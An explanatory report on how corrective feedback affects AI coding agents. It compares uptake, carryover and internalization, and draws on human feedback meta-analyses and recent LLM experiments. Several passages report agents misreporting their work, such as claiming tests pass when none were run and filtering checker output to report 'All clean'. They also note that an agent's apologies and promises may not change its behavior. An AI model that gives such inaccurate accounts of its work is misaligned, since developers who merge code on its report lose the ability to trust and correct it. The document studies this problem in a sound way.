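# Which forms of corrective feedback change an AI agent's later behavior

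## What counts as corrective feedback, and as a change in an agent's behavior?

Corrective feedback is information that something a learner just did was wrong or should be done differently. Teachers give it to pupils, coaches give it to athletes, and people now also give it to software built on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) count several hundred papers on self-correction and verbal feedback in these models, up from a handful in early 2020. Whether a correction changes what the software does later depends on what "later" means and on what happens to the words after someone types them.

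### Agents, context and weights

An agent is a language model that works in steps toward a goal, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. The model writes a command, a surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the text so far, and the model reads that text and writes the next command. This repeats until the model writes a closing report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also defines agents as pursuing their goals with little or no human oversight. The closing report is important because, with so little oversight, it is often the only part of the work that a person reads.

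The context is the text a model takes as input when it generates its next output. It includes the user's request, the model's earlier turns, the results of its tools and any instructions the surrounding program adds before them. A correction typed into the conversation becomes part of the context.

The weights are the numbers inside the model. Training sets them, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. To produce the next piece of text, a computer turns the context into numbers, combines these with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and picks a likely continuation from the result. In training, a program scores the model's outputs or compares them with examples, then adjusts the weights to make better outputs more likely.

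A typed correction can change a model's next output a great deal because it becomes part of the context the model works from. Tayal and colleagues give the example of a user who points out an error in step 3 and suggests dividing by 2 instead of 4. The message redirects that piece of work but leaves the model itself unchanged for future tasks.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) says that weights "usually remain fixed after deployment", unless the developer keeps training the model. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, keeps training its Composer model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company gathers billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions and turns the users' reactions into rewards, single numbers that score an attempt. It then recalculates the weights and can release a new version as often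 as every five hours. The weights change in a training run after the conversations, not during them. Each run uses a great many users' reactions together, so one developer's complaint contributes very little. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy enough to need large batches.

### One fault, five corrections

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a function that misreads dates. The agent edits the function and reports, "Fixed. All tests pass," but its command log contains no test run.

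In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from logged work sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the breakdowns they identified in such sessions. The unrun tests are a simple case, but not a typical one. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user's challenge. Most (69.3%) overstated what genuine work had achieved, while misreported actions made up 3.8% and misreported check results 6.2%. In one case the agent did run a code checker, but filtered the output down to a line giving the number of files checked, and reported "All clean." Later validation found a formatting error. The unrun tests are a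 useful example because the log shows whether the agent ran the test command.

The developer could answer in at least five ways.

- A bare verdict: "That is wrong."
- The fault, named: "You reported that the tests pass, but you never ran them."
- The fix: "Run the test suite now and correct your report to match the output."
- A standing rule: "From now on, run the test suite before you report a test result."
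- A rule with its reason: "From now on, run the test suite before you report a test result, because I merge the code on the strength of your report and nobody checks it after me."

Existing classifications divide feedback differently. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya et al., 2024) separates users who only make the model aware of an error from users who add information about the error or how to fix it, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) keeps that division. Under it, the bare verdict belongs to the first group, and the named fault and the fix belong to the second. The two rules fit less well, because the 2024 paper defines feedback as a comment on the model's last response and a rule is mostly about future responses. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang et al., 2025) reserves the word "corrective"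 for direct edits and fixes, and classifies verdicts as "evaluative" and critiques as "guidance". The broader sense of corrective feedback includes all five messages, provided each responds to something the agent did. The same rule typed before any work began would be an instruction.

Research on human learners supplies three properties for comparing such messages. Specificity is how much information a correction contains. *Real-time cognitive-affective dynamics of failure feedback in a technology-based learning task* describes a range from simple verification to an explanation of the error and guidance toward improvement. Timing is whether the correction arrives during the work, right after it or after a delay. Level is whether the correction is about the result, the method, the agent's own checking or the agent itself. These match the levels of task, process, self-regulation and self in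 *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, a meta-analysis of educational studies.

### Uptake, carryover and internalization

"The agent learned from the correction" can mean any of three things, and they come apart easily.

Uptake means that the agent's next attempt at the same task repairs the fault the feedback named. Suppose the developer tells the agent that its report was unfounded. The agent then runs the tests, three of them fail, and it reports three failures. This is full uptake even though the date function is still broken, because the feedback was about the report, and the new report is accurate.

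An agent can also do what the feedback asks and still fail the task, so counting only finished tasks misjudges what the feedback did. *Seq@K* (2026) studied models that revise their work under repeated feedback, and had annotators judge whether each revision met the requests in the feedback. Many revisions that met all the requests still failed the task because the repair had broken something that worked before. Other revisions changed material that nobody had questioned, and in the coding tasks some models resubmitted the failed program unchanged.

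Carryover means that the agent avoids the corrected fault in later tasks without being told again. Within one conversation, the correction is still in the context when the next task begins, but in a later session it may not be. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, every session starts with a fresh context and keeps only saved text from earlier sessions, namely instruction files that the user writes and notes that the agent writes from the user's corrections. The company advises users to add a line to the instruction file when they type the same correction as in the previous session. It also describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration", so a saved rule makes the wanted behavior more likely but does not guarantee it.

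Internalization means that training on feedback has changed the model's weights, so that its first attempts improve with no feedback in the context. The model's developer has to do this training, because a chat message alone cannot change the weights, however it is worded.

With the unrun tests, a correction can easily achieve one of these and miss the others:

- The developer types the fix. The agent runs the tests and corrects its report. A week later, in a new session, it again reports a pass with no test run in the log. There was uptake and no carryover.
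- The developer types the standing rule, saves it in the instruction file and moves on to other work. The agent runs the tests before every later report, but nobody returns to the date function, and its false report stays in the project's records. There was carryover and no uptake.
- The developer types "That is wrong" and closes the window. The company that makes the model later trains on thousands of such sessions, and its next version runs tests unprompted more often. There was internalization, while the agent in the original conversation never made a second attempt.

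Studies of human movement make a related distinction between performance and learning. *Deliberate Practice and Motor Learning Principles*, a paper on training people to lift safely, holds that feedback has promoted learning only if the improvement persists after the feedback is removed, and recommends a retention or transfer test to check. Some learners come to depend on the feedback and get worse when it stops. An agent that obeys a rule in its instruction file is still receiving feedback, because the file supplies the rule in every session. Such an agent has carryover, which may be all its user wants, but if the standard for people is applied strictly, only internalization would count as learning.

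### What a bare retry would have repaired

Agents often fix a mistake when someone simply asks them to try again. A model's output is partly random, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed, and the request is itself a hint that something was wrong. The no-feedback baseline is how often agents fix a mistake when given only this request.

In a hypothetical example, a developer responds to 100 failed attempts with only "try again", and the agent repairs 60. After 100 comparable failures, the developer names the fault, and the agent repairs 80. Naming the fault accounts for only 20 of those 80 repairs, so someone who saw only the second group would credit it with four times its real effect. The 20 is also a net figure, because naming the fault might have led to 25 repairs that a retry would have missed and prevented 5 that a retry would have produced.

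Retrying alone can also account for much of the improvement in experiments with real models. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had thirteen open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) attempt problems up to ten times, with a checker to verify each answer. In one condition, a second model, the teacher, wrote feedback on each failure and was told not to give the answer away. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the share solved rose by 20.7 percentage points with unguided retrying, 24.7 with feedback the model wrote for itself, and 36.9 with feedback from the best teacher available for each model. The best feedback therefore added 16.2 points to unguided retrying, less than half of the 36.9-point gain, and picking the best teacher for each model probably overstates even that contribution.

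The effect of a retry also depends on whether the model can see its earlier attempt, as it could in the unguided condition that Cupiał and colleagues used. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared that arrangement with a clean start in small code models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The clean start did best at the two smaller sizes and about as well as anything else at the largest. Keeping the failed program in view lowered the smaller models' scores by 6 to 7 percentage points, and error output from running the program had no detectable advantage over a placebo message. A correction could therefore do better than a retry in the same conversation but worse than a retry in a new one. Both experiments used short tasks and open models, some of them tiny by current standards, so the size of the baseline gain from an unguided retry is unknown for a leading agent on a day-long task, though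 it seems safe to assume there is one.

To show that a correction carries over to later tasks, a study has to find that the agent repeats the fault less often over many tasks than it does on similar tasks without the correction. A single task without the fault is almost no evidence. If an agent claims to have run tests that it didn't in 10 tasks out of 100, the task after a correction has a 90% chance of being free of the fault even if the correction had no effect.

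### Apologies and restated rules

After any of the five corrections, the agent may well apologize, say it should have run the tests, and promise to always run them before reporting. This reply is not itself a change in behavior. Like the original fault, the promise is a statement about the agent's own conduct that nothing in the log supports. Making the promise doesn't change the weights, but it does add text to the context, which could make the agent somewhat more likely to run the tests. Only the agent's later commands can show whether it has that effect.

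*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined models' replies to users who disputed a claim. Of these replies, 32.7% contained an explicit apology. Models stood by the disputed claim in 58.7% of the replies with an apology and 68.1% of those without one, so an apology is a poor guide to whether a model has revised its claim. These percentages are not failure rates, because standing by a claim is the right response when the user is mistaken. Apologies became more frequent as the challenge became stronger, from 22.5% of replies after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones.

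An agent's acknowledgment of a correction is not much better evidence that its behavior has changed. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models an ambiguous request and clarified it in a later turn. They note that a model can acknowledge the correction and still produce work influenced by the interpretation the user ruled out. Their score for leftover traces of that interpretation was about twice as high in coding tasks (0.256) as in writing tasks (0.125). For the unrun tests, evidence of a change would be a test command in the log before the next report, and a report that matches the command's output.

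## How much does feedback help people, and when does it harm them?

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that feedback nearly always improves performance. *Feedback Interventions*, a short 1998 article by Kluger and DeNisi, traces this belief mainly to Edward Thorndike and Ammons. Thorndike's law of effect held that reward strengthens the behavior before it and punishment weakens it, so news of success and news of failure should both help. Thorndike himself noticed in 1913 that school grades can impede learning, which he blamed on grades comparing pupils with one another and containing little specific information. Ammons reviewed fifty years of studies in 1956 and concluded that feedback increases both learning and motivation, but he left out some unfavorable results. One of his sources, Pressey, had built a mechanical device that showed students at once whether their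 multiple-choice answers were right. Pressey found that it improved learning in most cases and reduced it in some, such as Russian vocabulary, but Ammons reported only the improvements. Ammons also took the fact that people like to receive feedback as evidence that it improves their work.

### The 1996 meta-analysis

Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi tested the belief with a meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining the results of many studies. The analyst first converts each result into an effect size, which puts a typing test and a mathematics exam on one scale. The usual measure, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's average. If pupils who received feedback average 74 points on a test, pupils who received none average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is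 0.4. The analyst then averages the effect sizes, usually giving larger studies more weight because chance distorts them less, and looks for moderators, which are features of the studies associated with larger or smaller effects.

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996) combined 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 66% of those who didn't. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance.

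"Lowered" here means that people who received feedback did worse than people who didn't, though they may still have improved. Chance will produce some negative results in small studies even where feedback helps, but Kluger and DeNisi concluded that it could not account for so many. The tone of the message could not explain them either, because feedback about failure and feedback about success had similar effects on average.

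Comparing people who got feedback with people who got none accounts for whatever they would have achieved anyway, as the no-feedback baseline does for agents. The effect sizes are hard to compare between people and agents. A *d* of 0.41 depends on how much people differ from one another, while experiments on agents mostly count problems solved, so one measure can't be converted into the other without knowing the spread.

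### Where feedback sends attention

Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory to explain the harm. In this theory, people compare feedback with a goal or standard, and a gap between the two prompts them to act. They can attend to only a few gaps at a time, and only those gaps affect their behavior. Feedback changes behavior, sometimes for the worse, by moving attention from one gap to another.

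The theory arranges what people can attend to in a hierarchy. At the bottom are the details of the task and how to learn it. Above them is motivation for the task as a whole, and at the top are wider concerns, including the self. If a supervisor points out to a trainee entering invoices that she puts the month before the day, she will think about dates. If he tells her that she is ten invoices short of her target, she will probably think about working faster. If he tells her that she is the weakest trainee he has had, she may spend the next hour thinking about her job and keep getting the dates wrong.

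Kluger and DeNisi give two reasons why attention to the self harms performance. It uses up mental resources that the task needs, and it produces feelings that interfere with the task. Both effects should matter more when the task is hard. On a simple task, attention to the self may even help, much as an audience improves people's performance on tasks they find easy.

The moderator analyses mostly fit this account. Feedback containing praise or destructive criticism had weaker effects than feedback without cues to the self. Pleasantness cannot easily explain both results, since praise is pleasant and destructive criticism is not. Setting a goal alongside the feedback strengthened its effect, which Kluger and DeNisi attributed to goals keeping attention on the task. Effects also grew as tasks became simpler or more familiar, so the people who most need feedback gain least from the usual kinds.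 Overall, feedback in the 1996 paper became less effective as attention moved up the hierarchy toward the self. Differences between tasks altered that pattern in ways Kluger and DeNisi admitted they did not understand. For instance, they had no theory of why feedback on playing tennis should work differently from feedback on managing employees.

Their explanation for why tone showed no effect is more tentative. People seem to react to feedback in two ways at once. A larger gap between result and standard, in either direction, raises arousal and makes people think more about the task. The direction of the gap determines how pleasant the news feels, and pleasant news makes people think more about other things. If arousal and pleasure affect performance differently, praise and criticism could have the same effect on average but quite different effects in a given case.

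The evidence for the theory is indirect. Kluger and DeNisi inferred where people's attention went from the kind of feedback they received, and studies that used praise may have differed from the rest in other ways. Their 1998 article is mostly about motivation and does not cover how feedback affects learning processes. The 0.41 is an average effect on performance, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain would have lasted once the feedback stopped.

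### From 0.79 to 0.48

A much larger estimate became famous in education. In 2007 John Hattie and Helen Timperley put the average effect of feedback on achievement at 0.79. They combined existing meta-analyses, giving each equal weight regardless of how many studies or people it included. In 2020 Hattie, Benedikt Wisniewski and Klaus Zierer re-estimated the effect from individual studies in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*. They searched 32 earlier meta-analyses, found 732 studies and kept 435, with 994 effect sizes and about 61,000 participants. The weighted average was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative.

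Wisniewski and colleagues then removed 35 extreme values, which lowered the average to 0.48. The most extreme came from a meta-analysis of music as a reward, which listed five effects above 5 and two above 10. An effect of 10 means the two groups' averages are ten standard deviations apart, which does not happen in classrooms. The team could not reconstruct the figures from the original studies, and the meta-analysis's author did not reply to them.

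Several changes could explain the drop from 0.79 to 0.48. The older method could count a study two or three times if it appeared in several meta-analyses, and the new one removed duplicates. Three of the older meta-analyses had also contributed averages that were too high. Wisniewski and colleagues think the main cause was that they excluded studies from outside education, studies that did not measure learning, and studies with too little statistical detail to check. That is plausible, but they did not work out how much each change contributed.

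Wisniewski and colleagues could rule out one possible explanation, the formula for weighting studies. A fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, and each study's weight is 1/*v*, where *v* is the variance in its result due to chance. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect differs between studies, and the weight is 1/(*v* + τ²), where τ² is the variance of those true effects. Suppose *v* is 0.02 in a large study and 0.20 in a small one. The large study gets ten times the weight of the small one under the fixed-effect model, but less than twice the weight under the random-effects model if τ² is 0.20. The feedback literature contains many small studies with large effects, so choosing the random-effects model raised their average, which would have been 0.41 with the fixed-effect model.

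Their results for separate groups of studies are more useful than the overall figure:

| Group of studies | Effect sizes | Average *d* | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective feedback | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information feedback | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |
| Compared with a control group | 713 | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.46 |
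| Compared before and after | 244 | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.69 |
| Journal articles | 843 | 0.49 | 0.45 to 0.53 |
| Dissertations | 116 | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.46 |

Wisniewski and colleagues classify feedback by how much information it gives the learner. Reward and punishment convey almost nothing beyond approval or disapproval. Corrective feedback tells learners whether they were right and usually what the right answer was. High-information feedback also addresses how learners regulate themselves, for example how they monitor their attention or motivation. The researchers conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains, and that students gain most when they learn why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time.

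The ordering is probably real, at least between reward and the other two, but the 0.99 should be treated with considerable caution. It comes from 42 effects that vary far more than chance would produce. The researchers sorted studies by reading their abstracts, and they could assign a type to only about a third of the effects. Most importantly, the table compares different studies with different pupils and tests, so it does not show that adding an explanation to a given correction would double its effect. The definition of high information is also poorly suited to that question, since advice on how to perform a skill better could count as ordinary corrective feedback.

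Research design changes the average effect by about 0.2. In a before-and-after study, pupils may improve because of practice, other lessons or getting older, and the calculation counts all of that improvement as an effect of feedback. The studies with control groups average 0.42, almost exactly the figure from 1996, but the two meta-analyses share some of their studies, so the match is not independent confirmation. Even 0.42 may be too high. Journals seem less likely to publish weak or negative results, and in this collection the lopsided pattern that such selection produces appeared among journal articles but not among dissertations. The problem is general. *Differences Between Published and Unpublished Effect Sizes* (Texas Center for Learning Disabilities, 2017) describes an analysis of 81 meta-analyses in which published studies reported effects 0.18 larger, on average, than unpublished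 ones.

### Apples and oranges

Some critics object to computing such averages at all. *Critique of peer-reviewed articles on John Hattie's use of meta-analysis in education* reviews a dispute in which Snook and colleagues and Terhart questioned whether meta-analysis can determine what works in schools. A commenter on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) complained that Hattie averages before-and-after comparisons with comparisons between groups, as if they measured the same thing. The gap between 0.63 and 0.42 supports the commenter's complaint.

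*Feedback Revisited*, a post on the blog Visable Learning, which is critical of Hattie, treats the drop to 0.48 as confirmation that his effect sizes were never reliable. Other objections on the blog concern the word "feedback" itself. It quotes a complaint that one of the studies behind the older figure was really about behaviorist reinforcement, and a warning against the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things must be alike because they share a name. The warning seems the most serious criticism. The 435 studies include music played as a reward, comments from university students to their professors, and coaching for people learning a handstand, none of which is an option for someone deciding how to word a correction.

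Wisniewski and colleagues accept much of this. They defend pooling unlike studies as a first step toward learning which differences matter, and they warn against relying on the average alone. Effects also vary widely in narrower collections of studies. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes* covers only feedback that a computer gave on individual test items, and its 70 effects range from −0.78 to 2.29.

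Since 2021, researchers have mostly studied narrower questions instead of recalculating the overall average effect of feedback. *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes* (Mertens, Finn and Lindner, 2022) used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two kinds of feedback that no single study tested together, as long as studies compared each with the same third condition. According to Education Research Report's *The effect of feedback on academic achievement in technology-rich learning environments* (2024), Cai and colleagues (2023) gathered 182 effect sizes from 61 studies of learning with technology and examined which types of feedback did better. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) compared AI feedback with human feedback, both given to human learners. None of these covers feedback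 in general, so none replaces the overall average of 0.48.

Audit and feedback may be the closest human parallel to correcting an agent at work. A hospital or clinic measures what health professionals do, compares it with a standard and reports the result to them. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* found 292 studies that randomly assigned professionals to receive this feedback. Random assignment removes the main weakness of before-and-after studies. The studies also measured what people later did in their jobs, whereas most of the school studies used tests.

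### Which human mechanisms could a language model share?

We can't assume that the average effect of feedback on people also holds for AI agents. Feedback changes what people do by giving them information, directing their attention, affecting their motivation and leaving something in memory. Considering these effects separately may let us predict which human findings should apply to agents. The following sorting of those findings is a hypothesis, and experiments on agents could contradict each part of it.

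Of the ways feedback helps people, providing information has the closest counterpart in AI agents. A correction adds facts to the agent's context, whatever the speaker's tone. If feedback works mainly this way, a message should help most when it contains something the agent could not easily have discovered, such as which of two date formats the customer uses, and less when it repeats what a test run would have shown. The early evidence is mixed. A teacher's feedback worked better than self-written feedback in the experiment by Cupiał and colleagues, but real error messages did not detectably help the small models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. Like a person, a model has to be capable enough to use the information.

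Most language models contain an operation that engineers call attention, which assigns a weight to each earlier piece of text when the model computes the next one. In the standard design these weights add up to one, so irrelevant text can take some weight away from relevant text. This loosely resembles the limited human attention in Kluger and DeNisi's theory, but despite the shared name it involves no worry about one's job. Harsh comments about an agent could still do harm in another way. An apology is a likely continuation of a rebuke, so the agent may write a paragraph of apology when it should have written a test command. If so, a remark about the agent itself should do little damage when the message also states the fault clearly, and more when the message contains nothing else.

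Of the ways feedback affects people, motivation has the weakest counterpart in agents. This matters because Kluger and DeNisi's explanation of the harm rests mostly on motivation. A person who falls short of a goal may try harder, give up or reject the criticism. An agent does not dwell on criticism between tasks, but models learn from human writing, in which discouraged people stop early and encouraged people persist, so blame or praise might alter how many steps an agent takes before it reports. With the information held constant, praise, blame and appeals to high stakes will probably change an agent's work only slightly. This prediction would be wrong if encouragement alone produced many more repairs than a bare "try again". It does not cover reward in training, which changes the weights. Goals are a likely exception because a stated goal also tells the agent what counts as finished, so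 the human finding that goals strengthen feedback may hold for agents, though for a different reason.

Human and agent memory differ most in structure. A person remembers some of a lesson without deciding to, and the memory usually fades. An agent can keep a lesson in its context, in saved files or in its weights. A correction in the context stays there word for word until the surrounding program removes or shortens it. Its effect on the next task should then depend first on whether it is in the context when that task begins, and only after that on how well the developer phrased it. Research on human forgetting would have little bearing on a rule that the program reloads every morning. It might matter more for training, where new examples can overwrite what earlier ones taught.

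## How specific should a correction be?

If a correction helps an agent mainly by adding information to its context, a more detailed correction should help it fix more faults. A recent experiment on language models supports this prediction for the next attempt at the same task. Psychologists and teachers have studied the question in people for much longer, with more mixed results. Detail often helps people with the current task but does not reliably help them with the next one.

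### How much detail helps people

In *Focus on Formative Feedback*, Shute (2008) reviewed more than a hundred publications on feedback for learners. She divides a feedback message into verification, the judgment that an answer is right or wrong, and elaboration, information that guides the learner toward a right answer. Of the developer's five messages about the unrun tests, only "That is wrong" is pure verification.

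Shute generally recommends feedback that is specific and clear. Vague feedback can leave learners unsure how to respond, and they may spend effort working out what it means. But the evidence that more detail helps is inconsistent. Schimmel combined 15 experiments in 1983 and found no significant relation between the amount of information in feedback and its effect. In 1985, Kulhavy and colleagues had college students read a 2,400-word passage and answer 16 multiple-choice questions about it. Students who saw only the right answers did better afterwards than students who also got an explanation of each error and a pointer to the relevant part of the passage. Shute suggests that many learners ignore long messages and that length can dilute the main point.

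Two recent experiments with feedback written by language models also found that extra guidance added little. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) gave 321 high school students biology questions and feedback that withheld the answer. After a plain explanation of what was wrong, 64.2% of first revisions were correct. Adding concrete revision steps, advanced background knowledge or praise produced significantly fewer correct revisions. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026) studied students in an online programming course who had submitted faulty code. Students who saw descriptions of up to three faults needed about 18% fewer attempts than those who saw only error messages. Students who also got explanations and advice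 on what to do next needed about 16% fewer. The difference between these two groups is well within the margin of error.

How specific a correction should be also depends on the student's ability. In a 1976 experiment that Shute describes, high-ability students scored best when they learned only whether they were right, and low-ability students scored best with elaborated feedback. The type of feedback made no significant difference for students in the middle. Strong students can often find a mistake once they know there is one, while weak students may need someone to point it out.

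### Giving the answer or asking for it

A teacher who knows the right answer can supply it or try to get the learner to produce it. In *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake*, Lyster and Ranta (1997) analyzed 18.3 hours of recordings from four French immersion classes near Montreal, where children learned subjects such as science in French. They classified 686 corrections of the children's French and counted how often a child then produced the right form, which they call "repair". They use "uptake" for any response to a correction, so their "repair" is closer to what uptake means for an agent.

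| What the teacher did | Corrections | Followed by repair |
|---|---|---|
| Restated the sentence without the error | 375 | 18% |
| Said it was wrong and gave the right form | 50 | 36% |
| Asked for the right form, or paused for the child to supply it | 94 | 46% |
| Commented on the error without giving the right form | 58 | 45% |
| Asked for clarification ("Pardon?") | 73 | 27% |
| Repeated the error | 36 | 31% |

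The teachers' favorite method had the lowest repair rate. When a child said "l'eau érable" for maple sap, the teacher might reply "l'eau d'érable" and carry on. This reply gives the correct phrase but doesn't indicate that the child made a mistake. These teachers also repeated correct sentences to show approval, so children could easily mistake the correction for agreement.

Lyster and Ranta looked only at the child's next turn, so the table does not show that children learn more by finding the answer themselves. They describe any claims about learning as speculative. A direct question requires a reply, whereas after 69% of the restatements the lesson moved on, often because the teacher kept talking. The children's errors may also have differed, since teachers could choose to ask only when they expected a child to know the answer.

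Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, avoided some of these problems by randomly assigning people to types of feedback. They taught 400 adults to write equations for the length or cost of a fence. After each attempt, one group saw the correct equation, a second also saw a standard explanation, and a third also got an explanation of their own error from a language model. The fourth group got a series of guiding questions from a language model and didn't see the answer, at least at first.

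Neither kind of explanation reliably improved test scores more than the correct equation alone did. The questioned group resolved 64% of its errors during the dialogue, then scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups on harder versions of the practiced problems. This advantage was barely statistically significant and did not extend to questions beyond the practiced skills. The questioned group also practiced for 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the others, so the extra practice could account for the whole advantage.

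### When detail leaves people less prepared

The strongest argument against very specific feedback is that its benefits can fade once the feedback stops. In *Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning*, Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx (2004) varied the specificity of feedback during practice and then tested people without it. More specific feedback improved performance during practice, but the benefit did not last over time or carry over when the task changed. People who got more specific feedback also tried fewer different approaches.

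A trainee who is always told the right move makes fewer mistakes, so she gets less practice at recovering from them. Goodman, Wood and Chen (2011), in *Feedback specificity, information processing, and transfer of training*, found some support for this explanation. People with less specific feedback reasoned more explicitly and met more of the difficult parts of the task, which affected what they learned. But vague feedback is not better in general. Goodman and Wood, in *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning*, found that the effect of specificity depended on what people had to learn. The 2004 experiment suggested that people with more and less specific feedback may have learned in different but equally useful ways.

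The argument for withholding answers probably does not apply to an agent in ordinary use, because working through a problem does not change its weights. A developer who withholds the fix so that the agent will find it pays for the extra attempts and gets little in return, unless the agent saves something useful from them. Withholding answers could still be worthwhile in training.

### Three strengths of feedback for two models

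Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how well models repair a known error after corrections of different strengths. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and assumed those answers were correct. They then had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, make four faulty versions of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for another, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a command for deleting inactive user accounts loses the words that limit it to inactive ones, so it deletes every account.

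Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three short messages about each error in the style of a hurried user. The weakest said only that the answer was wrong, as in "Nope." The next pointed to the problem, as in "I think you mixed up cause and effect." The strongest gave the fix, as in "Other way around, X causes Y." Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers call the large model, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, then revised the faulty answers.

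For the no-feedback baseline, the researchers asked each model to improve the answer and look for gaps and inaccuracies. Because this prompts the model to check the work, it is a more demanding comparison than doing nothing. A third, stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the message containing the fix to judge whether each revision had repaired the planted error.

| Feedback | Large model: repaired | Added by this step | Small model: repaired | Added by this step |
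|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | | 49.2% | |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 3.4 points | 59.5% | 10.3 points |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 3.1 points | 65.9% | 6.4 points |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 2.8 points | 80.8% | 14.9 points |

Both models repaired more errors with each increase in detail. A bare verdict such as "Nope" produced about a third of the total gain. The small model improved most when the feedback gave the fix instead of only naming the problem.

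The order of the rows is more reliable than the size of the differences between them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the two weaker messages on only 400 faulty answers each, compared with 2,000 for the fix and the baseline. With 400 answers, chance alone could move a repair rate by about 3 points in either direction for the large model and about 5 for the small one. The paper also contains conflicting figures. A breakdown by error type puts the large model at 81.7% with no feedback, 84.9% with the bare verdict and 90.9% with the problem named, so naming the problem would add 6.0 points instead of 3.1. For the small model, the text once describes a rise from 42.7% to 77.9%, while the tables show 49.2% and 80.8%.

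In the same breakdown, the large model's repair rate for reversed causes fell from 84.8% to 79.6% with the bare verdict. The drop is small enough that it could be chance. The vague feedback could also have caused it, because a model told only that something is wrong may change a part that was right.

The planted errors differ from most mistakes that agents make. Each faulty answer was a strong model's work with a small change that a model with the right knowledge could notice. When an agent makes its own mistake, it may lack the knowledge to see the problem. The fixes in the experiment were also correct by design, because the model that wrote them had planted the errors. A real user can be mistaken, and a specific but wrong fix could do more damage than a vague complaint.

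### Why the weaker model gained more

The fix added 31.6 points for the small model and 9.3 for the large one. The large model gained less mostly because it had fewer errors left to repair. With no feedback, the small model left 50.8% of errors in place and the large model left 13.7%, so no correction could have added more than 13.7 points for the large model.

A fairer comparison is the share of those remaining errors that each message removed, which is the gain over the baseline divided by the baseline's failure rate. The fix removed 68% of the large model's errors (9.3/13.7) and 62% of the small model's (31.6/50.8), so by this measure the small model did not benefit more.

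Messages that didn't include the fix helped the large model more than the small one. Naming the problem removed 47% of the large model's remaining errors and 33% of the small model's, while the bare verdict removed 25% and 20%. The small model seems to have been less able to work out a fix from a description of the problem, which would explain why it needed to be given the fix. This resembles the 1976 result for students, although the large model, unlike the high-ability students, still did better with more detail.

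A model that leaves many errors unrepaired on its own may still gain little from feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a smaller test on a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, which repaired 48.5% of errors without feedback, almost the same as the small model. With feedback it repaired only 54.7%, a gain of 6.2 points.

The researchers' ranking, which puts the fix at the top, also differs from the one in research on human learners. Shute orders types of feedback roughly by complexity, with the correct answer near the bottom and a diagnosis of the learner's misconception near the top. The correct answer can be very short, but it leaves the learner almost nothing to work out. The amount of work left to the agent is probably a better predictor of whether it will repair a fault than the length or complexity of the correction.

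### Is real users' feedback too noisy to help?

Real users complain less precisely than Gemini 3 Flash did, and they often ask for things they hadn't mentioned before, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 examples of negative feedback from real conversations. They had a model exclude personal preferences, such as asking for a vegan version after requesting only a pasta recipe. With the users' feedback, the share of revisions that addressed the complaint rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

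These figures are much weaker evidence than the results for planted errors. Agreement between the automatic judge and human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for the 63 cases compared from real conversations. When a user says only that an answer is wrong, neither a person nor a model has the right answer to check the revision against. The researchers treat the judge's results for real conversations as an approximation. They also did not sort the results by how specific the users' messages were.

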